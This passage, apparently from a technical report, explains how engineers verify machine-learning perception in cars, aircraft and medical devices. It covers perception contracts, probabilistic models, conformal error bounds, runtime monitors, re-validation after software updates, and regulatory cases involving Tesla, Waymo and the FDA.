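The car doesn't brake when *e* is greater than *v*²/16 + 2. This is harmless if the estimate exceeds the true distance by no more than a certain amount:

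*e* − *d* ≤ 2 − *v*/10

The network may overestimate the distance by at most 1.5 metres at 18 km/h and 0.6 metres at 50 km/h. Above 72 km/h this limit is negative, so even perfect perception would not keep the car safe, and the engineer has to change the controller. The network may underestimate the distance by up to 5 metres, because the controller's specification forbids braking only when the obstacle is more than *v*²/16 + 7 metres away.

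These limits form a perception contract, which restricts how far the perceived state may differ from the true state so that the whole system stays safe. The contract doesn't refer to pixels, and it depends on the car's speed and the direction of the error. Mitra and colleagues note that contracts can be far more complex than a single error bound for all situations.

This contract is stricter than necessary, since it forbids missing a pedestrian 40 metres away, which would do no harm. The loosest requirement that prevents a collision is that whenever *d* is at most *v*²/16 + *v*/10, *e* must be at most *v*²/16 + 2. At 50 km/h, the network must report any pedestrian within 13.4 metres as being within 14.1 metres. The calculation assumes a stationary pedestrian and brakes that act instantly. A braking delay of a tenth of a second would use up the whole tolerance at 50 km/h.

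*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) turned this reasoning into a general theory. An estimate is acceptable if the system's action based on it preserves the invariant, even if the estimate is wrong. A safety argument then needs two claims, correctness and conformance. Correctness means the system stays safe as long as the estimates meet the contract, which engineers can prove with conventional tools. Conformance means the network's estimates do meet the contract.

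### A contract for keeping to a lane

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) built an early form of such a contract for a simulated electric car. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each camera image, and further software turns them into two estimates: the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between its heading and the lane. The steering controller uses only these two estimates. The car must never be more than 2 metres from the lane centre.

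The team chose the invariant that the car's tracking error, √(distance² + angle²), never grows from one step to the next. They then proceeded as follows:

1. They divided the car's possible positions and headings, up to 1.2 metres from the centre and 15 degrees from the lane's direction, into a grid of 40, 80 or 160 cells.
2. For each cell, they ran LaneNet on simulated images and fitted a linear formula that predicts its average estimate from the true values. This captures any systematic bias.
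3. An optimisation program calculated how far an estimate can lie from this average before the controller's response makes the tracking error grow. The contract for the cell is a circle just small enough to exclude all such estimates.
4. CBMC, a tool that verifies C programs, confirmed that the controller's code preserves the invariant for every estimate the circles allow.
5. The team ran LaneNet on test images and counted how many of its estimates fell inside the circle. They call this share the precision.

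The images showed roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. In parts of the grid, precision was above 90 per cent. With at least 300 images per cell, Hoeffding's inequality gives 90 per cent confidence for each cell that the true precision is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured value.

The proof of safety requires every estimate to lie inside its circle, so Hsieh and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the system is safe in the cells with high precision. If each estimate independently has a one in ten chance of falling outside, the chance that ten in a row all fall inside is 35 per cent. An estimate outside its circle doesn't necessarily cause an accident, since the tracking error may grow briefly and shrink again, but the proof no longer applies. The team also warn against reading precision as a probability of safety, because they sampled positions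 and conditions uniformly, and these aren't uniformly distributed in real driving.

Precision was lowest where the car was already centred and aligned with the lane. When the tracking error is almost zero, nearly any mistake in the estimate increases it, so the circle shrinks to almost nothing. Astorga and colleagues point out that an invariant requiring only that the car stay in the lane instead tolerates the largest errors in the middle. Low precision can therefore reflect the choice of invariant rather than poor perception.

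Astorga and colleagues look for less rigid contracts by alternating between two programs. The first learns a decision tree that covers the errors observed so far and writes it as a logical formula. The second tries to prove that this formula preserves the invariant and, if the proof fails, returns a counterexample for the next attempt. They applied this method to LaneNet and to a farm robot that drives between rows of crops.

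### Which light is safe for a landing

Contracts can also help define the operating domain. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a wide range of conditions and builds a contract from the network's errors in them. If the system stays safe with errors that large, the whole range is acceptable. Otherwise, engineers remove some of the conditions and repeat the procedure. They always keep at least one condition in which the system is known to work, so the procedure ends.

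Suppose the braking car's network overestimates distances by at most 0.3 metres at midday, 0.5 metres under street lighting and 0.9 metres when the car faces a low sun. The contract allows an overestimate of 0.6 metres at 50 km/h and 0.9 metres at just under 40 km/h. The manufacturer must therefore either exclude low sun from the operating domain or limit the car to the lower speed when it faces a low sun.

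*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies an algorithm of this kind to an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through a sequence of gates. The two flight systems have 6 and 12 state variables, compared with 3 for lane keeping on a straight road. For the landing, the algorithm found ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which the aircraft can touch down safely. It also found that a sun low on the horizon might make the landing unsafe. The analysis can't show that such a landing would fail, because it covers every sequence of errors the contract allows, including some that the network may never produce.

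### A taxiing aircraft as a Markov chain

A contract treats an error that occurs in one image in a million the same as one that occurs in every second image. A probabilistic model takes into account how often each error occurs. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies such a model to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from camera images. One of the two requirements Boeing proposed is that the aircraft never be more than 8 metres from the line.

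The study groups TaxiNet's estimates into a few classes and counts how often each estimate occurs for each true state. The resulting table is a confusion matrix. Here is an invented example with three positions and no heading:

| True position | Estimate "left" | Estimate "centre" | Estimate "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Centre | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Right | 1% | 9% | 90% |

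Suppose the controller moves the aircraft one position right when the estimate is "left", one position left when it is "right", and straight ahead when it is "centre". When the aircraft is on the right, there is a 1 per cent probability at each step that the estimate is "left" and the controller moves it off the taxiway. The matrix and the controller together form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. An aircraft that starts in the centre has a 4.1 per cent probability of leaving the taxiway within 100 steps.

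Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm calculate such probabilities for much larger models. Engineers can also work backwards from a system requirement. If the probability of leaving the taxiway within 100 steps must be at most 0.1 per cent, and the rest of the matrix stays roughly the same, the network may confuse left and right in at most about one in 4,200 images. To show this with the zero-failure bound, the tester would need about 12,500 independent images from the edges of the taxiway with no such confusion. Mitra and colleagues describe a tool, PACTI, that derives a perception requirement from a system requirement and the controller's contract, and can allow for a stated probability of failure.

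The probabilities in the matrix are estimated from a finite set of images, so the taxiing study also calculates confidence intervals for them. The images have to represent the conditions in which the system will be used. For object detectors, researchers have split the matrix by distance, and the analysis of the braking car would need the same split.

### The weakest assumption about the network

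*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a method that doesn't need error probabilities, and also applies it to the taxiing system. The method first checks whether the controller keeps the aircraft safe with perfect perception, which exposes faults like the braking car's problem above 72 km/h. It then leaves out the camera and the network and assumes that any estimate may occur wherever the aircraft is. A program then uses this model to compute which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft on the taxiway. The result is called the weakest assumption because it excludes only sequences that could lead to a violation.

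In the example with three positions, each "left" moves the aircraft one position to the right and each "right" moves it one position to the left. An aircraft that starts in the centre therefore leaves the taxiway exactly when the network has output "left" two more times than "right", or the other way round. The weakest assumption is that the two counts never differ by more than one. It allows "left", "right", "right" but not "left", "left".

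A runtime monitor can check this rule because the rule refers only to the estimates, not to the aircraft's true position. If another "left" would make the counts differ by two, the monitor can block the steering command. Developers can also extract requirements for training and testing, for example that the network must never answer "left" when the aircraft is on the right.

A network that always outputs "centre" also meets the assumption. In this model the aircraft then rolls straight ahead, but on a real taxiway a crosswind could push it off. Adding wind to the model would exclude such a network. It would also force the monitor to block some harmless sequences, because the estimates would no longer determine the aircraft's exact position.

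### Ten misses in a row

A Markov chain of this kind assumes that, for a given position, an error in one image doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Suppose the braking car's network misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of images. To compensate, the engineers change the controller so that it brakes if the network has found the pedestrian in at least one of the last ten images. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is

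0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

If a network misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of images and the misses are independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁰. If the misses are fully correlated, the network misses the same one pedestrian in ten in every image, perhaps because of a dark coat, and the probability is 0.1, a billion times higher. Even a little correlation raises the probability greatly. If the network never recognises one pedestrian in a hundred and misses the others independently in 9.1 per cent of images, its overall miss rate is still 10 per cent, but the probability of ten misses in a row is 1 per cent.

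The aircraft example has the same weakness. If the aircraft starts from the centre, the model gives two successive "left" estimates a probability of 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02 per cent. If glare causes the first wrong estimate and is still present in the next image, the probability could be close to 2 per cent. Engineers can include glare in the model as a separate state with its own confusion matrix, but only if they know that glare is the cause. Otherwise, they have to measure errors over whole encounters or drives.

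### Error bounds for a whole drive

Conformal prediction uses measured errors to set a limit on the next one. Suppose a tester sorts 99 measured errors by size. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the new ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99. This holds for any distribution of errors, as long as the errors are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they occur carries no information.

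Successive errors on one drive are not exchangeable. A simple remedy is to calculate a separate limit for each time step from many drives and divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. For 90 steps and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, this requires at least 1,799 drives. With only that many, the limit for each step is the largest error observed at that step. Limits that loose often make it impossible to prove that the system is safe.

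*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025) presents a better method, which uses the fact that perception errors often depend more on where the vehicle is than on how much time has passed. The method divides the possible states into regions and records the largest error in each region on each drive. Each drive counts as one sample, so the method allows errors within a drive to be correlated. Conformal prediction then sets an error limit for each region, and the permitted probabilities of exceeding these limits add up to 5 per cent. Reachability analysis calculates every state the vehicle could reach if its errors stay within the limits. With a probability of at least 95 per cent, the vehicle stays within the calculated states for the whole drive.

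The team tested this on two systems:

- Mountain Car is a standard simulation in which a weak car has to gain momentum on one hill to climb another. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images. With seven regions, the widths of the calculated position ranges over 90 steps added up to 4.360, compared with 5.508 for the best earlier method, which sets limits by time step. With only two or three regions, the new method did worse than the best earlier one.
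- A racing car at one tenth of full size takes a corner using lidar. With nine regions, the analysis guaranteed a distance of 20.95 centimetres from the walls, compared with at most 19.99 for the earlier method.

The improvement is therefore substantial for Mountain Car but only about a centimetre for the racing car. The computation is also slow. The best Mountain Car result took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the earlier method. A strength of the work is that the team used separate drives to choose the regions, calculate the limits and test them. On 2,000 test drives of Mountain Car, the errors stayed within the limits in 95.2 per cent of cases.

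A 95 per cent guarantee allows the vehicle to leave the calculated states on one drive in 20, which is far too often for a road vehicle. Lowering this to one in 10,000 with seven equally weighted regions would take about 70,000 drives. The guarantee also covers only drives under the same conditions as the drives used to calculate the limits. Geng and colleagues obtained valid limits for blurred images by including the blur in the drives they used for the calculation.

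### Why nobody can prove conformance

Methods that prove properties of networks can't show that a network meets its contract. Mitra and colleagues explain that these proofs relate a network's outputs to its inputs, whereas a contract relates the outputs to the true state, which isn't one of the inputs. To prove that the braking car's network never overestimates a distance of 13 metres by more than 0.6 metres, an engineer would need a formula for all the images a camera can produce of a pedestrian at that distance. Nobody has one, so engineers have to use data to assess whether the network meets its contract. Astorga and colleagues recommend extensive testing with field images and synthetic images of rare situations.

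Nevertheless, the contract makes such tests more informative. A tester can fit a car with accurate extra sensors, compare the network's estimates with the measured values, and record every violation, including dangerous errors that cause no harm during the drive. Astorga and colleagues give the example of an estimate that does no harm on a dry road but can still count as a violation because the contract also covers other speeds and wet surfaces.

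Contracts work best for quantities that an instrument can measure, such as the distance to the lane centre. The braking car's contract refers to the distance to a pedestrian, so testing whether the perception system meets it still depends on whom the labellers counted as a pedestrian.

In use, the car can't check the contract directly because it doesn't know the true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) reverses the contract by computing, for each estimate, the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the most dangerous state in that set. For example, if an estimate of 20 metres in heavy rain could mean anything from 14 to 22 metres, the controller assumes 14.

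They tested this in simulation on cruise control systems that rely on LaneNet and the object detector YOLO, using 45 scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and lengthened the journeys by an average of 2.8 per cent. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to non-conformance, meaning that the computed set sometimes didn't contain the true state. They trained another neural network to compute these sets, so the safeguard also depends on how well that network's training data represent the road.

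### Systems with foundation models

The contracts described so far cover only a few numbers, such as a distance and an angle. Developers now also use foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of text and images, which can describe an entire scene. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues set out a research agenda for making systems with such models safe. They argue that the model should fill in an explicit world model, such as a list of the objects in the scene with their positions and relations, and that other software should plan the route from that list. Safety requirements concern objects and distances, so engineers can check them against the list. Zheng and colleagues argue against both verifying the model as a whole and treating it as a black box.

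Zheng and colleagues want a precisely defined interface between the foundation model and the rest of the system. An entry such as "pedestrian" should come with its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the time and place for which it is valid, and the conditions in which the model is reliable. Outside those conditions, the interface should report "unknown". A contract for the interface states what the rest of the system may rely on. They cite state-dependent conformal bounds as one way to express the uncertainty.

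The interface can also introduce errors. If the model detects a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.4 and the interface drops every object below 0.5, the planner receives a list without the pedestrian. It may then plan a route that is provably safe given that list but hits the pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues therefore want engineers to verify the conversion from model output to world model as a separate step.

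The agenda also includes using foundation models in verification, as long as another program can check their output. In the TARGET system, for example, a language model translates traffic rules into a small formal language, and a program checks the translation before turning it into simulated test scenes.

Zheng and colleagues identify four open problems:

- turning informal requirements such as "maintain a safe distance" into precise specifications;
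- making sure that the world model matches the physical world;
- combining proofs, statistics and test results into a claim about the whole system without reducing them to a single score;
- keeping that claim up to date while the system is in use.

One proposal is to start with tasks whose results a program can check, then move to contracts for realistic chains of components, and then to complete vehicles. Direct verification of foundation models would come last, beginning with small models that guard larger ones.

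Zheng and colleagues report no experiment that tests this plan as a whole, and the existing case studies give little evidence that it will work for street scenes. The lane-keeping contract covers two estimated quantities and the Mountain Car analysis covers one, but a world model of a busy junction may contain dozens of objects, and their number changes from one image to the next.

### Networks that go straight from image to steering

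Perception contracts need a point between perception and control where an engineer can read the estimated state. Miao and colleagues state that their method is for systems with these two stages. An end-to-end network, which turns images directly into steering and braking, doesn't produce such an estimate.

Engineers can still derive a requirement for the action. For the braking car, the network would have to output "brake" whenever *d* is at most *v*²/16 + *v*/10. A tester needs only the true distance and speed to check this. Ghalan and colleagues similarly derived a limit on steering errors from the width of the lane.

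Engineers lose the main advantage of a contract when they use an end-to-end network. With a separate controller, they can prove how the car will respond to every permitted estimate, and then only have to test the estimates. With an end-to-end network, they have to test the response as well. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, they also can't tell directly whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian but didn't brake.

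Some developers train the network to output a list of detected objects alongside its planned path. A contract for this list doesn't constrain the path, because the network may calculate the path without using the list. But if a separate program checks the path against the list and rejects dangerous paths, engineers can derive a contract for the list from what that program needs. Zheng and colleagues would rather build the system around an explicit world model from the start. A manufacturer designing a new car could do this, but one that already has an end-to-end network would have to replace much of it.

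## Re-validation when the surroundings or the model change

A failure rate, a proof or a perception contract describes one version of a network under stated conditions, but the network and its surroundings can both change after release. Hospitals buy new scanners, electric scooters appear on the streets, and manufacturers retrain their networks. In their draft, ISO/IEC recommend that organisations planning an analysis consider software updates, improved algorithms and new data, because these can affect when the analysis has to be repeated. Repeating the whole analysis after every change would be very expensive, so engineers need to know which evidence still holds.

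| Change | Example | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | a new scanner, camera or kind of weather | results for the old conditions | failure rates, calibration and contract tests in the new conditions |
| New frequencies of familiar cases | more driving at night | the failure rate in each condition | the overall failure rate, the share of reports that are right |
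| New meaning of the correct answer | scooter riders now count as pedestrians | images and recorded outputs | labels, and every error rate based on them |
| New model version | a retrained network | images, labels, simulated scenes and the contract | test results, proofs about the network, monitors based on its internal values |

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. The inputs can change (covariate shift), the frequency of each class can change (label shift), or the correct label for the same input can change (concept shift). Two or more of these often occur together, for example when a new hospital has both a different X-ray machine and sicker patients.

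### Chest X-rays from another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of such a combination in an older study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it, was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

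Part of the higher score probably came from recognising the institution rather than signs of pneumonia in the lungs. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH images, so ranking the images by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Neural networks could also identify which of the two institutions an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A pneumonia network can pick up the same clues, but they don't help it detect pneumonia in images from Indiana.

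How often a network's positive reports are right also depends on how common pneumonia is. Suppose a network detects 90 per cent of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90 per cent of the other images at any hospital. At Mount Sinai's rate of pneumonia, 82 per cent of its positive reports would be right, but at the NIH's rate only 10 per cent would be. A hospital that knows the network's error rates and its own mix of patients can calculate this percentage without new tests, just as a carmaker can recalculate a failure rate for a winter with more night driving. The calculation is wrong if the cases themselves have changed too, for example if the new patients have milder pneumonia that is harder to see.

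Changing what counts as a correct answer can greatly change a detector's measured performance, as the relabelled KITTI street scenes show. The original labels marked 896 pedestrians, and Penquitt and colleagues counted another 683 under their most inclusive rule. A detector that found exactly the original 896 would have a recall of 100 per cent under the old labels and about 57 per cent under the new ones. No program can discover such a change in definition from the images alone, so someone has to follow changes in traffic law or medical guidelines and have the test data relabelled.

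### What a runtime monitor can observe

A runtime monitor may be able to detect signs of new inputs while the system is in use. Cheng and colleagues point out that in conventional runtime verification, a program can often measure the state it is checking. A perception monitor, however, has no ground truth to compare the network's output with, so it has to rely on indirect signs of an error.

One sign is an unfamiliar image. To detect one, developers can train a network to compress and redraw images, using only images from the operating domain. If the network's redrawing of a new image differs greatly from the original, the new image is probably unlike the training data.

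Another sign is unusual values inside the network. The simplest check measures how far each neuron's value lies from its average on the training data, and raises an alarm beyond three standard deviations. This overlooks unusual combinations. Suppose two neurons both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. Values of +2 and −2 pass both separate checks, but the combination hardly ever occurs. The Mahalanobis distance *D* takes the correlation into account:

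*D*² = (*x*² − 2ρ*xy* + *y*²) / (1 − ρ²)

It is 8.9 for the values +2 and −2, but only 2.1 for +2 and +2.

A related method records which neurons are on for each training image. In use, it raises an alarm if the pattern for a new image differs from every recorded pattern by more than a set number of neurons. By design, it accepts every training image, including any that the network gets wrong, so it does not warn of errors on familiar images.

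A monitor can also use the network's confidence, but networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar images. Temperature scaling reduces this problem by dividing the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into confidences. In a network with ten classes, a raw score 12 points above all the others gives a confidence of 0.9999, and a lead of 6 points gives 0.98. Dividing the scores by 3 lowers these confidences to 0.86 and 0.45, so a threshold of 0.6 separates them. With this divisor and threshold, Cheng and colleagues could filter out a large share of the clothing pictures shown to their digit classifier.

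None of this helps much when a detector misses an object completely. *TRIM* (2026), a work on monitoring lidar detectors, points out that the detector may then produce no candidate whose confidence a monitor could check. The detector's internal values can still contain a trace of the object. In lidar detectors, the early layers are more informative than the last ones because their finer resolution suits the sparse data.

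A disagreement between sensors can also reveal a missed object, for example when the lidar measures something solid where the camera network reports an empty road. But *TRIM* notes that extra sensors used only for monitoring aren't always worth their cost, and heavy rain may affect both sensors at once. A monitor can also apply the consistency rules for video, which catch physically implausible motion but not a pedestrian the network never detected.

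### Missed alarms and false alarms

Most monitors calculate a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for familiar images and 2 for unfamiliar ones. The braking car's camera takes 36,000 images an hour, almost all of them familiar:

| Alarm threshold | False alarms on familiar images | False alarms per hour | Unfamiliar images missed |
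|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 5,700 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 820 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 49 | 84% |

This monitor has a high AUC of 0.92, meaning that a random unfamiliar image has a 92% chance of getting a higher score than a random familiar one. Even so, no threshold in the table would be usable in a car that reacted to every alarm.

The monitor could wait for three alarms in a row. This reduces the number of false alarms, though by less than it would if neighbouring images were independent. It also adds a delay, because the third image arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and at 50 km/h the car travels 2.8 metres in that time. Cheng and colleagues stress this delay because an alarm is useless once full braking can no longer prevent a collision.

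Novelty detectors can be weak predictors of failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares five of them on a robot control network that completed 40.3 per cent of its tasks. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that raised an alarm and the share of successes that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.64 on tasks they had seen before and between 0.55 and 0.70 on new ones. The detector with the lowest score on the seen tasks had the highest on the new ones, and several scores varied by 0.07 or more between runs, so the ranking is uncertain. On another set of tasks, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.78 on seen tasks and 0.63 on new ones.

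These low scores are partly due to a mismatch between novelty and failure. A robot can drop a familiar cup yet pick up an unfamiliar one without trouble. A novelty detector that worked perfectly would flag only the unfamiliar cup, so it would miss the failure and raise a false alarm about the success. The figures come from robot tasks and may not apply to street scenes, but the mismatch exists there too.

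### Tesla's visibility monitor

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has a runtime monitor for poor visibility. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it introduced a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver. Without radar, a monitor can no longer compare the camera data with data from a sensor that glare doesn't affect.

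The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, identified nine crashes involving Tesla's FSD in poor visibility, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the system failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its vision, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA also found other crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that an update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labels, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

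This is evidence that the monitor can miss glare and airborne dust, but it doesn't show how often. The investigators started from crashes, so they didn't count the drives where the monitor gave a timely warning. In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view and alert the driver, and which conditions it can't recognise at all. The investigation covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), and NHTSA has not yet decided whether the system is defective.

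The letter also asks for any comparisons of performance between versions and for Tesla's definition of "regressions", a term Tesla often uses in its internal documents as a measure of performance.

### New errors behind a better average

In software engineering, a regression is something that worked in the old version and fails in the new one. Engineers look for regressions by running both versions on the same cases and comparing the results one by one. Suppose a manufacturer retrains a yes-or-no pedestrian classifier and tests both versions on 10,000 images of pedestrians:

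| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The failure rate has fallen from 1.0 to 0.8 per cent. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 50 corrected errors to 30 new ones would occur in only about 3 per cent of such tests, so the improvement is probably real. But suppose the images include 60 people in wheelchairs, of whom the old version missed 3. If all 30 new errors are misses of wheelchair users, and the new version still misses the same 3, it misses 33 of the 60. The failure rate for wheelchair users has then risen from 5 to 55 per cent, even though the overall rate has fallen.

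A practical rule for updates requires every version to pass a list of critical cases and limits new errors for each group of people and each condition. Forbidding all new errors would block almost every update, because retraining changes most of the weights and so nearly always changes the answer on some borderline images. Developers should also examine each new error, because 30 unrelated mistakes need a different response from 30 missed wheelchairs.

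Comparing versions also saves labels. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two give different answers, so

*P*(new version wrong) ≤ *P*(old version wrong) + *P*(answers differ)

The last term can be measured without labels. The manufacturer can run the new version in its existing cars without letting it control anything, and count how often its answers differ from the old version's. Suppose earlier tests showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that the old version fails less than once in 10,000 encounters. If the two versions then agree in all of 29,956 independent encounters under the same conditions, the new version fails less than twice in 10,000, with at least 90 per cent confidence. If they disagree, only the disagreements need labels to show which version is better. In the example, that means labelling 80 images instead of 10,000. This method can't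 test how the new version would drive, because the old version still determines what the camera records next.

### Reusing proofs

A proof about the old network's weights doesn't automatically apply to the new ones, but if it left some margin, its conclusion may still hold after a small change. The two-neuron network computed *y* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*) for brightness values between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output never exceeded 0.2, and the requirement allowed up to 0.3. Suppose an update changes each weight on *a* and *b* by at most 0.04. Since *a* + *b* is at most 1.2, the input of each ReLU changes by at most 0.048 and *y* by at most 0.096. The new output is therefore at most 0.296, which meets the requirement. If the weights change by up to 0.05, the same argument only shows that the output is at most 0.32, so the engineer needs a new proof.

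In deep networks, such changes can grow from layer to layer, and retraining soon uses up the margin. But a new proof can reuse work from the old one. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) save how a branch-and-bound tool split the problem for the old network and start from that split when verifying the updated one. On average, this made verification 2.4 times as fast for small image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu networks. This helps with networks that a tool can already handle, but it isn't enough to make the braking car's camera network verifiable.

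Perception contracts preserve more of the earlier work. If only the network changes, the proof that the controller is safe under the contract remains valid, and engineers only have to retest the network's estimates. If only the controller changes, they have to derive a new contract, but they can check the recorded estimates against it. They may need more recordings, since the new controller can bring the car into positions the old one avoided.

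### School buses and a software update

Waymo's December 2025 recall shows how an update to one component can make another unsafe. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's driverless cars sometimes stopped or slowed down, then drove on too early. NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* (2025) describes one car that drove around the front of a bus and passed close to students getting off.

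According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had features to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. The new predictions sometimes caused the older features to treat the car as blocking the bus and direct it to move on. Waymo reports that the sensors for detecting people continued to work and that no collisions occurred. Testing object detection alone would therefore not have found the problem, and earlier tests of the older features no longer applied once their inputs had changed.

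Manufacturers often release an update to a few vehicles first, so that they can stop if problems appear. A small release can easily miss problems that occur only in rare situations. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all issued between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet drove about two million miles a week, so there was about one citation per 1.5 million miles over the roughly nine weeks from the broad release in mid-September. At that rate, a trial of 100,000 miles would have had a 94 per cent chance of producing no citations. Citations undercount the violations, since the first known event didn't lead to one, but the trial would still have been more informative if Waymo had counted encounters with school buses instead of miles, or had staged such encounters.

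Waymo engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. Waymo released a correction to all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November, after a validation it described as successful, but the violations continued. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin from January 2026 and hasn't yet determined their cause. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents had occurred after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) includes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

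The later incidents show that the validation in autumn 2025 was not enough to establish that the cars would now stop reliably for school buses. Their number doesn't prove that the correction made no difference, because they occurred over a longer period and while the fleet was driving more miles. They may also have other causes, which NHTSA also wants to identify, as Engadget reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

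Until a correction is ready, a manufacturer can reduce the operating domain. NHTSA describes another recall in which Waymo's software could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed software to detect these zones.

### Approving an update in advance

American carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need NHTSA's approval before they install new software. Makers of medical devices, by contrast, normally have to submit a change to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for review if it could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a network every few months would therefore mean a series of submissions.

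Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance recommends that a plan contain:

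- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for making and testing them, which covers the data, the retraining, the acceptance criteria and the release of the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another.

A plan for the pneumonia network might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for X-ray machines from two more makers. The protocol could require a new test set from each machine, a minimum sensitivity on each set, and no significant drop in performance on images from the machines already in use. If the network failed any of these tests, the manufacturer could not release the update under the plan. Extending the network to detect tuberculosis would change the device's intended use and require a new submission. Changing the plan itself would generally require one too.

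Such a plan suits new inputs and model versions that the manufacturer can foresee. Its value depends on the acceptance criteria, which the manufacturer proposes and the FDA reviews before anyone has seen the updated network. If the criteria required only a better average, an update could pass while missing far more cases of pneumonia in children. The retrained pedestrian classifier likewise improved on average while missing more than half of the wheelchair users.

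## Choosing a combination of methods for a given system

A manufacturer can test a perception system on labelled images, search for failures in simulation, prove limited properties, derive a perception contract and monitor the system in use. None of these methods is sufficient alone, and some contribute very little to certain systems. The right combination depends on how complex the system is, what task it performs, what happens when it fails and how much its surroundings will change.

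### What researchers have used

Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems*, searched four databases for papers that validated complete AI systems in realistic settings. Of 1,164 papers, 90 met their criteria. The methods fell into four groups:

- trial, which means using the finished system in its real surroundings or a close copy (55 papers);
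- simulation, in which the surroundings are artificial (31 papers);
- model-centred validation, which tests only the AI model, usually on data kept back from training (15 papers);
- expert opinion, in which an outside specialist judges the system (3 papers).

Only 13 papers combined several methods, and all of these included a trial.

The review also sorted the systems by complexity, counting 21 simple systems that were little more than a model with a user interface, 36 with at least two components and 31 with many components, such as automated cars. Ten of the 15 papers with model-centred validation covered simple systems. About 20 of the 31 papers on robots and cars used simulation. Myllyaho and colleagues advise developers to consider carefully whether testing only the model is suitable for a system with several components.

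These counts show which methods researchers chose, but not which methods found the most faults. Only three of the papers described a system that a company was actively using, and 76 didn't discuss the validity of their own results. Still, trials can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. For example, a service robot for a care home displayed the words "touch me", and people touched it all over instead of on its screen. The developers had tested the robot in a laboratory first, but they discovered this only in later trials.

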